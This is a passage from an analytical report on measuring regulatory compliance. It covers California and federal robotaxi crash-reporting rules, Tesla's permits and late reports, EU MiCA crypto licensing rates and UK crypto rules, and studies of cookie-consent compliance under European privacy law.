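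California's 2026 rules added a narrower sanction, which lets the DMV restrict where, when or how fast a company's cars may drive without suspending the whole permit. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that the DMV said earlier corrective measures had not stopped such incursions. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and no vehicles collided. Like Cruise, Waymo had the right permits when the DMV acted. The restriction applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, but Waymo may still drive on other roads.

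### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all of the driving under certain conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

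A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use at the time or shortly before. Under the original order, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of receiving notice of them. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June, and extended that deadline to five days. The amendment also removed the duty to report autonomous vehicle crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet no other reporting trigger, such as a serious injury, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the order kept its basic structure.

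Crash figures from before and after these changes are not directly comparable. If a company had 100 reportable crashes a year under the old order and 30 of them were too minor to report under the new one, its count would fall to 70 without any improvement in its driving or reporting. California's own crash reports do not provide a separate check, because the state plans to align them with the June 2025 version of the federal order, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

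Outsiders don't know how many reportable crashes occur. This is the usual problem with incident reporting, and it will also affect reports from AI developers. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically learns of almost every serious crash, while one without such data may hear only from customers, police or lawyers. The second manufacturer could therefore file fewer reports despite having more crashes.

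Outsiders also can't see everything that companies submit. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that a company may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Cruise's omission concerned what happened during the crash, which the written account should describe. If a company withholds that account from the public, only NHTSA can judge whether the report is complete.

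The quarterly reports that robotaxi companies send to the CPUC have similar gaps. Platform Aeronaut, an independent tracker, marks redactions and incomplete submissions in the filings for the first half of 2026. It found more than 4.2 million Waymo trips in the second quarter, but it could identify only 87 Waymo vehicles from the first quarter's filings, compared with a national fleet of roughly 3,000. Some of that difference is due to cars in other states, and Platform Aeronaut warns that its vehicle figures are not a count of the active fleet.

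### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla after noticing that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The order had required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

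NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 potentially late reports. Tesla had by then filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 driver-assistance crash reports in the federal data, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Dividing 123 by 2,308 gives about 5%, the closest available estimate of the share of Tesla's reports that were potentially late.

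That 5% is not the share of crashes that Tesla reported late. NHTSA was looking for delays of several months, so its list may omit reports that were only a week or two overdue. Some of the listed reports may have been on time, if Tesla really did not hear of the crashes until months afterwards. The list may also include crashes that are not in the driver-assistance total. Above all, the calculation leaves out any crash that Tesla never reported.

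In September, NHTSA told Tesla that it had received information about possibly unreported crashes that customers had described in complaints and claims, and asked for a list. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles allegations in complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data do not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had attributed to a drunk driver, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for reportable crashes. The letters contain no findings, so they do not establish how many reports were missing.

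NHTSA quoted a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation per day for failing to provide required information, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a company would reach the cap after a combined total of about 5,000 days of violations, for example by filing 100 reports that were each 50 days late. Cruise's $1.5 million settlement with NHTSA was about 1% of the cap.

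### Tesla's permits and the limits of the rules

In March 2025 Tesla was one of 30 companies with a California permit to test with a safety driver. It reported no test miles under that permit in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and took no steps that year towards driverless approval, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Other companies together reported more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025. The DMV does not require reports on systems below Level 3, the level at which the software no longer needs constant supervision. A company can therefore drive cars with Level 2 software throughout California and correctly report zero miles.

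Tesla's Bay Area ride service also falls outside the rules for autonomous passenger services. A senior CPUC official said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla holds the same type of permit as a limousine operator, which does not require the safety data and quarterly reports that Waymo and Zoox must file. New York City's transport department reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Cybercabs, which appeared on the city's streets in 2026 with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the city said Tesla was testing a "supervised" feature and did not need a permit.

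Tesla's argument is close to the one Uber lost in 2016. Both companies put a human behind the wheel and said the software needed supervision. The DMV treated Uber's cars as autonomous vehicles under test, but regulators have looked at Tesla's service and accepted that its supervised system is driver assistance. Tesla's lack of an autonomous passenger permit is therefore not a violation they have overlooked. Tesla still has some discretion over which rules apply, because that depends largely on how it designs and classifies its software.

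Tesla does apply for permits where it wants to run cars without a driver. In August 2026, Nevada approved it for up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the county that includes Las Vegas, and approved Waymo and Aviari for up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). California's route is longer. A company starting from zero would need to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it could apply to deploy.

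Texas long let driverless cars operate without a special permit. A law passed in 2025 now requires companies to get state authorisation before using driverless vehicles commercially. Applicants must state, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law and that the driving systems comply with federal law. They must also give the authorities a plan for emergency crews. Texas does not set a minimum number of test miles, so its system relies much more than California's on what companies say about their own vehicles.

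Federal vehicle standards rely on self-certification too. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable standard, and began selling rides in it in Austin in September 2026. A day later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the certification was valid, including whether Tesla had decided for itself that some of the standards did not apply to an automated vehicle. *US-Behörde knöpft sich Teslas Robotaxis vor* (ntv, 2026) reported that a car like the Cybercab needs a federal exemption and that Tesla could face heavy fines for operating without one. NHTSA had not ruled on that when it opened the inquiry. Tesla's shares fell by more than 5% on the day the inquiry opened, according to *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

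## Crypto licensing in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), applied to an industry that was already operating, whereas robotaxi companies in California get a permit before they carry passengers. MiCA gave existing firms until 1 July 2026 at the latest to obtain a licence or stop serving EU customers. On the best available count, about one in five had a licence by then. The law required the rest to leave, which makes it a large test of whether firms respond to regulation by leaving a market. How many did leave is much less certain than how many had licences.

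### What MiCA requires

MiCA covers exchanges, custodians (which hold crypto for customers) and related services such as advice. Before MiCA, most member states only required crypto firms to register under anti-money-laundering rules. A firm needed a separate registration in each country where it operated, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *As MiCA's transitional periods expires, Europe's crypto market faces a reckoning*. A MiCA licence from one national regulator is valid across the Union.

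The licence is harder to get than the old registrations. According to *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended*, by Ecovis, a Lithuanian law firm that handles applications, an applicant needs €50,000 to €150,000 in capital, depending on its services. It must also satisfy the regulator about its governance, internal controls, risk management, computer systems and finances. *Europe Crypto Report 2025*, by the crypto research company Coincub, put the minimum cost of licensing and compliance at about €60,000, up from €10,000 in the cheapest countries, and the wait at six months or more.

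The full rules took effect on 30 December 2024. Firms already operating lawfully under national rules could continue until 1 July 2026, or until a regulator granted or refused them a licence, if that came sooner. New firms had no grace period. Member states could shorten the transition or refuse to offer one, according to the *Statement on MiCA transitional measures* (2024) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators. ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States under Article 143* (2024) shows that Germany, Ireland and Greece chose 12 months, while Spain, Czechia and Estonia allowed the full 18. In the spring of 2026, an unlicensed exchange could therefore operate lawfully in Spain but not in Germany.

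### How many firms had a licence

ESMA compiles a public register of licensed firms from information that national regulators send it. According to its *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)* page, ESMA republishes the register weekly, so new licences appear with a delay. Firms that lose their licence stay on the list with the date of withdrawal, so counting every row overstates the number of firms currently licensed.

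Coincub found 12 licensed firms in early 2025. By the spring of 2026 there were 183, according to its *Europe Crypto Report 2026*, but only 14 of those could run a trading platform with its own order book. Hogan Lovells gives 194 for May. The data company Kaiko counted about 210 in late June, according to Lambert (2026), *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers*.

Sources put the number of licences at the 1 July deadline between 244 and 281. Ecovis and Turner (2026), in *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave*, give 244, while *EU VASPs After MiCA*, by TRM Labs, gives 281. TRM, which sells software for tracing crypto transactions, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Ecovis says its figure does too, so geography does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that some counts include banks and certain other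 regulated financial firms, which can enter the market by notifying their regulator instead of applying for a licence. KPMG, for example, combines both routes in its total of 12 firms for Cyprus.

That number can keep rising because firms can still apply, but they may have to do so without any EU customers. In December 2025 ESMA told national regulators to treat last-minute applications with "considerable caution", even if applicants had to wind down their services while they waited.

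### How many firms needed one

Ecovis also estimates that 75% to 80% of the earlier platforms have left the European market or are leaving, but it doesn't explain how it reached that figure. A similar figure had circulated for more than a year. Coincub's 2025 report predicted that 75% of Europe's 3,167 registered crypto firms would lose their registration by June 2025. Coincub based that prediction on the dates when national transition periods would end, so it forecast expiring registrations rather than counting departures.

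The Ecovis percentages do not fit Coincub's total either. If 244 of 3,167 earlier firms got licences, 92% did not. For 244 licences to leave 75% to 80% of firms unlicensed, there must have been about 980 to 1,220 earlier firms. That is close to other estimates of how many firms were actually operating. Kaiko put the number with earlier registrations at more than 1,200, and TRM Labs' *What the First Quarter of MiCA Tells Us About CASP Authorizations* had estimated more than 1,000. The Ecovis range is therefore plausible as the share of active firms without a licence, but it does not show how many of those firms left.

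The choice of denominator changes the result roughly ninefold:

| Earlier population | Size | Share licensed, if 244 | Share licensed, if 281 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entries, end of 2023 (DL News) | 11,597 | 2% | 2% |
| Register entries, end of 2024 (Coincub) | 3,167 | 8% | 9% |
| Licensed or registered firms, end of 2024 (EBA) | 2,525 | 10% | 11% |
| Firms seen operating (TRM Labs) | 1,343 | 18% | 21% |

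The largest total comes from DL News, a crypto news site that added up the entries in official registers. Its article *How MiCA threatens to unleash purge of crypto firms in Europe* found that most of them, 9,372, were in Czechia, where registration was quick and cheap. The figure of 2,525 that CoinGeek quotes comes from a European Banking Authority opinion, EBA (2025), which drew partly on questionnaires that 52 national anti-money-laundering authorities completed.

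Registers overstate the number of businesses, partly because many entries belong to companies that never operated. TRM found more than 1,800 entries on Poland's register but could identify only 241 firms offering crypto services under a Polish registration. Some companies also appear several times, because the old rules required a registration in each country. Coincub's *VASP Registration Report 2024* lists 13 new registrations worldwide for the American exchange Coinbase in 2024 alone. An exchange with registrations in five countries needs only one MiCA licence, so dividing licences by old registrations would put its compliance rate at 20% even though it has complied fully.

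The numerator of the compliance rate is also flawed, because it includes some licensed firms that were not on the earlier registers. Coincub listed only 11 crypto firms in Germany before MiCA, but TRM found that the German regulator had licensed 55 by the deadline, which would give a compliance rate of 500%.

TRM's 1,343 is the best denominator of the four because TRM tried to establish whether each firm was operating. If compliance means holding a licence, 281 of those 1,343 firms, or 21%, were compliant on 1 July 2026. The count depends on TRM's own data and misses firms in countries without a public register. TRM also gives two different figures for unlicensed firms, 1,062 in one place and "over 1,200" in another. The higher figure would lower the rate to about 19%. Kaiko's count a week earlier gave a rate of just under 18%, which is close to both.

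### Countries that issued few licences or none

The licensing rate varied widely between countries. Regulators in Malta, Cyprus, Ireland and Luxembourg together issued 63 licences, compared with 101 firms that TRM had found operating there (62%). Italy licensed nine of 145 firms (6%). Lithuania licensed eight, compared with 383 firms operating under its registration (2%), and Poland licensed none of its 241.

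Much of this difference probably predates MiCA. Firms that wanted easy registration had gone to Lithuania and Poland, so those countries started with more firms that could not meet a demanding standard. A low rate there does not mean local managers were more willing to break the law.

Firms in Poland could not get a licence at home, however well prepared they were. MiCA applies directly in every member state, but each state needs national legislation that empowers a regulator to handle applications. According to Ecovis, Poland's president rejected that legislation three times. Piotr Żelek, a Polish lawyer quoted in Coincub's 2025 report, said firms could prepare an application but there was no authority to receive it. By the deadline, some firms were limiting their business, asking customers to move their assets, or considering a move to another member state.

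Removing the 241 Polish firms from the denominator raises the European rate from 21% to about 25%. This adjustment is rough because some of those firms may have obtained a licence elsewhere. Ecovis lists Greece, Hungary and Romania as other countries that had issued no licences by the deadline, and Kaiko had counted ten such countries a week earlier.

Customers in those countries can still use a licensed service, because firms licensed abroad can serve them. TRM found 34 licensed firms operating in Spain, for example, but the Spanish regulator had licensed only 12 of them. The lack of a national procedure mainly hurts local firms that cannot afford to relocate.

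### What happened to the firms without a licence

A firm without a licence on 1 July could withdraw, pass its business to a licensed firm, or carry on illegally. TRM's figure of 1,062 unlicensed firms includes firms that did any of these, as well as any that had already stopped trading.

**Withdrawal** takes time. ESMA (2026) told unlicensed firms on 23 June to immediately stop accepting EU customers and advertising to them. The firms could provide only the services customers needed to sell or move their crypto, and had to set a date for closing any remaining accounts. So a firm that still held customers' assets on 2 July was not necessarily breaking the law. The most prominent firm to withdraw was Binance, which Turner reports was winding down its EU services before the deadline. Its case shows that even a large firm could fail to get a licence, although Hogan Lovells says that MiCA has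 generally favoured established firms.

**Absorption** can mean that a licensed company buys an unlicensed one or only takes over its customers. ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026) urged licensed firms to bring existing customers across before July. Many of these transfers may be from an unlicensed company to a licensed one in the same group, with the same brand. Customers might notice little change, but a count of companies would show one licensed firm and one exit. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), expected many customer relationships to move or end, and activity to concentrate in fewer firms.

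Regulators most need to measure illegal service. According to FMA Liechtenstein, ESMA's register includes a separate list of entities that have broken the rules on licensing or on serving EU customers from abroad. The list had about 16 names in early 2025, and Unlock Blockchain later reported 164, including the exchange MEXC. Counting those 164 as non-compliant and the 281 licensed firms as compliant would give a compliance rate of 63%, but the list contains only entities that a regulator has caught, and some of them may never have had a national registration.

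A compliance rate that excludes departed firms depends almost entirely on how many of the 1,062 are still trading. If they all left or transferred their customers to other firms, compliance is 100%. If 15 stayed, it is 95%. If 90% left or transferred their customers, about 106 firms remain and the rate is 281 out of 387, or 73%. If only half did, it is 35%. The compliance rate can therefore be 21% or close to 100% with the same number of licences.

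A count of firms also gives a tiny exchange the same weight as one with millions of users. The exchange OKX estimated that 41% of crypto app downloads in Europe in the year to May 2026 went to exchanges missing from ESMA's register. OKX has a MiCA licence and competes with those exchanges, so it would gain from a crackdown on them. The final deadline had not yet passed, so many unlisted exchanges could still operate lawfully under national rules. If OKX counted Binance as unlisted, some of those downloads went to a company that was about to withdraw. Downloads also don't show how much people traded. The estimate does suggest that a large share of new customers were choosing unlicensed exchanges shortly before the law required those exchanges to stop.

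Those customers still wanted crypto after the transition ended. Hogan Lovells warns that they may turn to foreign or non-compliant platforms, and notes that EU investors were already buying non-compliant stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to a currency) through decentralised exchanges, which run on software and fall outside MiCA. Foreign firms may also legally serve an EU customer if the customer approaches them entirely on the customer's own initiative, an exception known as reverse solicitation. ESMA calls the exception narrow, but an outsider who sees a French customer using an offshore exchange cannot tell which side made the first approach.

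Enforcement had begun before the deadline. Italy's securities regulator had ordered several platforms to stop unlicensed services and fined one issuer for offering crypto to the public without a compliant disclosure document. The French regulator relied on blacklists and public warnings against providers based abroad. Both regulators and their Austrian counterpart also complained that purely national enforcement had limits. A national regulator has much less hold over a company that runs a website from another continent than over one with staff and assets in its own country.

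By August 2026 the deadline had forced unlicensed providers to withdraw from Cyprus, according to Cyprus Mail's *Licence, logo or lookalike?* (2026). Fraudsters were using the change as a pretext to target investors. A customer who expects a message about moving assets to a new company is easy to deceive with a false one, and compliance rates do not measure this harm from providers leaving the market.

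### What a licence shows about conduct

Holding a licence is closer to substantive compliance than holding a registration, because a regulator has examined the firm. But regulators differ in how carefully they examine firms. In July 2025 ESMA published a review of how Malta's regulator had licensed one crypto company. It found that the regulator had good expertise but had granted the licence before adequately addressing some risks. Hogan Lovells reports that other national regulators then became more cautious, which may have held down the number of licences. Some firms already well into the process faced stricter expectations than when they had applied.

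TRM rated two of 90 licensed firms (2%) as high or severe risks, against 30 of 244 unlicensed ones (12%). The ratings are TRM's own and cover only the firms it had assessed that had recent blockchain activity. In total, the two groups sent similar shares of their money directly to, or received them directly from, illicit or high-risk addresses, at 0.07% and 0.09%. The gap in risk came from a small number of unlicensed firms, and half of the unlicensed firms had no measurable illicit exposure.

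The comparison suggests that licensing screened out some of the worst firms, along with a much larger number of apparently harmless ones. It does not show that MiCA made any firm behave better, because the ratings cover the year to 6 July 2026, almost all of it before the deadline, and cleaner firms may have been more likely to be licensed.

### Britain's register and its advertising rules

Britain has a narrower regime. Since January 2020, crypto exchanges and custodians doing business in the country have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which examines their controls against money laundering. In January 2023 the FCA reported that, of the 265 applications it had dealt with, it had approved 41 (15%) and rejected 29 as incomplete (11%). The other 195 (74%) were withdrawn or refused.

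The British 15% and MiCA's 21% have different denominators. The FCA's figure is a share of applications, while TRM's is a share of firms in business, so a firm that never applied lowers the European rate but not the British one. If 265 firms had applied in Britain and another 135 had ignored the rule, about 10% of all 400 would be registered.

Companies that withdrew their British applications did not necessarily leave the market. They could move their staff abroad and continue to accept British customers online. Britain restricted this in October 2023 by extending its financial advertising rules to crypto. Firms anywhere in the world now need FCA registration or authorisation, or the approval of an authorised firm, to promote most crypto products to British consumers.

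The FCA issued 1,702 alerts about illegal crypto promotions in the first year of those rules. According to the *Financial Times*, only 54% of them, or about 920, led to the removal of the material. That percentage measures how often the FCA got the promotions it had found taken down. The share of all crypto advertising that was legal could have been much higher or lower. Companies whose advertisements were removed may also have continued to serve British customers.

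In October 2025 the FCA went further and took the exchange HTX, formerly Huobi, to the High Court, alleging that it had illegally promoted its services to British consumers. TRM also lists HTX among the firms that held a national registration in Europe and never obtained a MiCA licence. Its earlier registration would have counted as formal compliance in one country while the firm was allegedly breaking the law in another.

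### The rule on identifying senders

Licensed crypto firms must also follow the "travel rule", which requires them to send information about the sender and recipient with each transfer. Banks have long done this, and the EU extended the duty to crypto firms in December 2024 (Jones Day, 2025). The crypto firms must collect and store these details for each transaction and give them to the authorities in an investigation.

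The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tracks how many countries have adopted the rule. In June 2025 it reported that 85 of 117 jurisdictions (73%), excluding those that ban crypto firms or plan to, had passed the necessary legislation. The figure includes any country that has passed the law, even if none of its exchanges sends the required information, so it does not measure compliance among firms.

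The EU shows how much the two measures can differ. Its regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so the legislative rate rose to 100% on a single day in December 2024. The exchanges' systems could not change that quickly. In 2025 the EBA warned that many crypto firms lacked effective controls against money laundering, and that some tried to get around supervision. The EBA's evidence came from 2022 to 2024, almost entirely before the EU's travel rule took effect, so it describes the industry's starting point.

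Measuring how many firms comply would require sampling their transfers and checking whether the correct details arrived with each one. The share of transfers that comply could differ widely from the share of firms that do, as with drone flights and their operators.

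## Cookie consent under European privacy law

Cookie consent is much easier to check than crypto transfers, because anyone can open a website and see what it stores in their browser. Researchers have used software to check hundreds of thousands of European websites, so compliance data is far better for cookie rules than for drone, robotaxi or crypto rules. But three studies with data from August to October 2024 found compliance rates of about 31%, 15% and 4%, because they applied different tests to different websites.

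### What the law requires

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many websites and build a profile of them.

Two European laws restrict tracking cookies. The ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs that information to work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets the standard for valid consent. Visitors must be free to refuse and must consent through a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count. They must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

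In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) argue that the GDPR barely changed what websites had to do about cookies, because the EU's highest court later interpreted the pre-GDPR definition of consent just as strictly. The threat of large fines was new, and they think panic about it probably explains why so many websites rushed to add cookie banners.

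Many regulators conclude from these laws that refusing must be as easy as accepting, which in practice means a "reject all" button beside the "accept all" button. Regulators disagree about some details, so any single test applied across Europe will misjudge some banners. The French regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one does not. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Italian regulator has even discouraged an equal path for the two choices.

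Websites have a strong reason to make tracking hard to refuse. Nouwens and colleagues reviewed four studies in which removing the reject button from a banner's first screen raised the share of visitors who accepted tracking by 13 to 30 percentage points. In the deterrence model, the main cost of complying is probably the advertising revenue a website loses when more visitors refuse.

Software can test a website without its owner's help. It opens the page in a clean browser, records the cookies, reads the banner, clicks "reject" and checks what happens next. But a website that doesn't track anyone doesn't need a banner, so a missing banner doesn't show whether the website complies unless the software also looks for tracking. The two largest banner studies avoid this problem by calculating rates only for websites with a banner, which leaves out every website that tracks visitors without showing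 one.

### Three studies and their pass rates

Dimova and colleagues studied archived copies of 11,364 websites with national addresses, such as .fr or .de, in 30 countries. They replayed 25 snapshots taken between September 2018 and September 2024 and used software to look for a reject option anywhere in the cookie banner.

Their 31% is a share of the 2,479 websites that had a detectable banner throughout those six years. Of these, 73 (2.94%) offered both an accept and a reject option at the start and 760 (30.66%) did at the end. Because the researchers followed the same websites, the rise can't be due to new websites with better banners joining the sample. But the figure leaves out websites that added their first banner after 2018, and the archives are incomplete. In a manual check of 500 websites, the method captured only 53% of the banners. The software also detects only about 65% of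 the banners that lack a reject option, so 31% is too high if it counts the rest as compliant.

In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues tested up to 10,000 popular national websites in each of 31 countries, including Britain, and could collect data from 254,148 of them. They found a consent banner on 169,901 sites (67%), and 25,789 of those banners (15%) passed. To pass, a banner had to show accept and reject options of similar prominence on its first screen. It also had to let visitors choose between purposes, such as advertising and measurement, with no optional purpose already ticked. The researchers call this minimal compliance because their software did not check whether tracking began before the visitor answered or whether the explanation was adequate.

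In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) tested what websites do after a visitor refuses cookies. Their software opened the banner's settings, rejected every category of cookie it could, browsed further pages and recorded the cookies in use. In October 2024 it analysed 1,312 popular English-language websites from eight locations, including Ireland. All of them used banners from OneTrust or Cookiebot, two of the largest suppliers. When the software visited from Ireland, 96.18% of websites had at least one violation. On 86%, it found cookies that it had rejected. On 90%, it found cookies that the banner didn't list, so visitors had no chance to refuse them.

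| Study | Websites in the rate | Test | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 with a banner from 2018 to 2024 | A reject option on any screen | 2.94% (73) in September 2018; 30.66% (760) in September 2024 |
| Nouwens and colleagues | 169,901 with a banner, August–September 2024 | Similar accept and reject options on the first screen, a choice of purposes, nothing optional pre-ticked | 15% (25,789) |
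| Tang and colleagues | Up to 1,312 using certain suppliers, visited from Ireland, October 2024 | No rejected, undeclared or contradictory cookies after a refusal | 3.82% |

### How one website can pass and fail

Suppose a website's cookie banner has a bright "accept all" button beside a pale "reject" link, and the site keeps tracking visitors who click the link. It passes the test used by Dimova and colleagues because a reject option exists, but fails the one used by Nouwens and colleagues because the link is harder to see than the button. If the owner replaces the link with a matching button and adds a settings menu, the website passes both tests. It still fails the test used by Tang and colleagues, because the tracking continues. A website that never tracks visitors who refuse, but puts its reject button on a second screen, would fail only the test used by Nouwens and colleagues.

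Denmark had the highest share of banners with a reject option in both banner studies, at 61% and 72%. But only 17% of Danish banners passed the full test that Nouwens and colleagues applied, which put Denmark twelfth of 31 countries. Spain came first with 28%, although only 58% of its banners had a reject option.

A stricter test doesn't always give a lower compliance rate, because studies also use different samples. Nouwens and colleagues found that 45% of banners had a reject option on the first screen. At about the same time, Dimova and colleagues found that only 31% had one on any screen. The 31% figure covers only websites that had shown banners since 2018, and some may have kept an old design. Nouwens and colleagues also counted labels such as "accept only necessary", which made up about 27% of their reject options.

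The 96% violation rate comes from an unusually demanding test. Tang and colleagues pooled ten rounds of visits, and a website failed if it set a single stray cookie in any round. A website that did so at random on one visit in five would have an 89% chance of failing. In earlier studies that they cite, Bollinger and colleagues found that 21% of websites ignored refusals, and Bouhoula and colleagues found that 65% did. Tang and colleagues also warn that what they call violations may not break the law, since the GDPR allows companies to process data on grounds other than consent.

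Counting failed websites can also hide an improvement. When the software visited from Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, 98% of websites had a violation, barely more than when it visited from Ireland. But it found an average of 29 third-party cookies per website in Michigan and nine in Ireland, so European visitors were tracked much less.

### Regulators or banner suppliers

Many website owners get their banner from a consent management platform, a company that supplies ready-made banners and records visitors' choices. Nouwens and colleagues traced at least 67% of banners to such suppliers. The two banner studies differ on whether suppliers or regulators influence compliance more.

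Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found that those with more active regulators tended to have higher compliance. Compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cookie cases in a country and 0.62 with whether its regulator had published guidance. With only 23 countries, a few exceptions can shift these correlations. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance, yet 43% of its banners had a reject option in 2024, compared with 26% in the Netherlands, where the regulator had published guidance in 2019.

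The timing of changes in France is more persuasive. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator penalised Google and Meta because refusing cookies on their websites was harder than accepting them. Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more French websites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after the regulator issued its recommendation in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. The penalties against Google and Meta seem to have prompted French websites to change when guidance alone had not. However, the French rate is based on only 81 websites, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator. A privacy campaign group, noyb, was also filing waves of complaints across Europe at around that time.

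Nouwens and colleagues instead compared compliant websites with non-compliant ones at a single point in time. Choice of supplier explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance, guidance explained 0.8%, and a history of fines in the country had no detectable effect.

Guidance could not have explained much more than that 0.8% of the variation, because all the websites in a country have the same national regulator, so guidance can account only for differences between countries. A rough calculation from the country figures in the study suggests that those differences make up only 2% to 3% of the total variation, which means guidance explains about a third of what it could. The correlation of 0.62 that Dimova and colleagues found implies a similar share, since squaring it gives 38% of the differences between countries. Neither study shows that guidance caused the higher rates.

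The two studies' findings on enforcement differ, but they measured it differently. Dimova and colleagues counted cases, whether or not they ended in a fine. Nouwens and colleagues recorded only whether a country had a history of fines, so a single small fine counts as much as the €645 million that France imposed. Nouwens and colleagues caution that their result does not prove that fines are ineffective, because no complete record of fines exists and the effect may depend on size, timing and publicity.

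Both studies found large gaps between suppliers. In Nouwens and colleagues' figures, 65% of banners from the shop platform Shopify passed, compared with 41% from OneTrust, 17% from Usercentrics and 8% from CookieYes. Dimova and colleagues found a reject option on 55% of websites using Cookiebot and 13% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent. The rate was 27% among websites with no detected supplier.

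These gaps could come from the suppliers' default settings or from the kinds of customer each supplier attracts. A company that worries about the law may pay for an expensive product and also configure it carefully. The 17.8% may also be inflated, because the regression appears to cover all 270,369 websites the researchers tried to visit, including those without a banner. A website with no banner can't pass, and would fall into the same "no supplier" group as one with a home-made banner. Some of the apparent influence of suppliers may therefore be the effect of having a banner.

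Dimova and colleagues concluded that suppliers had contributed little to the rise in compliance, because it rose similarly on websites whether or not they used a supplier, and because no major supplier ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. For example, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after noyb had complained about hundreds of websites that used OneTrust. The researchers think the website owners, whom noyb had contacted directly, made those changes.

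This is good evidence that suppliers did not lead the improvement, but they may still have had enough influence over their customers' banners to do so. Suppliers have a commercial reason not to use that influence, since some advertise their ability to maximise consent and offer tools for testing which design gets the most acceptances.

### Tracking under active and inactive regulators

Another way to judge enforcement is to compare countries with different laws and regulators. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to known tracking companies. Help Net Security reported on the study in *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

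When the researchers visited the same websites from different places, the sites made an average of 4.2 tracker connections from Germany and 5.3 from Spain, compared with 11.2 from Australia and 11.7 from California. Overall, the sites made 50.5% fewer connections from the two EU countries than from the other eight. The website owners or the tracking companies must have been treating European visitors differently.

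The headline claim about enforcement is stronger than the data support. Yu and colleagues rated enforcement themselves, and both countries they rated "high" are in the EU, so the comparison can't separate the effect of active regulators from the effect of EU law. A tracker connection is also not in itself a violation. California lets websites track visitors until they object, so most of the extra tracking there may be lawful.

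South Korea is a better test because its law also requires consent in advance. Help Net Security reports that, in the same study, 75.9% of the most popular Korean websites connected to at least one tracker and 1.8% showed a cookie banner. At least 74% therefore connected to a tracker without showing a banner. Some may have had permission through another route, such as an account sign-up, but the gap is so large that many are probably ignoring the requirement. Yu and colleagues rate South Korean enforcement as "medium" because the regulator has concentrated on individual high-profile cases.

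Even in Germany, many trackers connect without consent. On 36 of the global websites, ignoring the banner led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections than clicking "accept", so about half of the connections were still made without any answer from the visitor. A connection gives a company the opportunity to keep the data, but doesn't prove that it did.

### The British regulator's sweep

Between 2023 and 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tested whether the country's most visited websites followed cookie rules and pressed the owners of failing sites to fix them. This produced the highest compliance rate on record for cookie rules, though all the figures come from the ICO itself.

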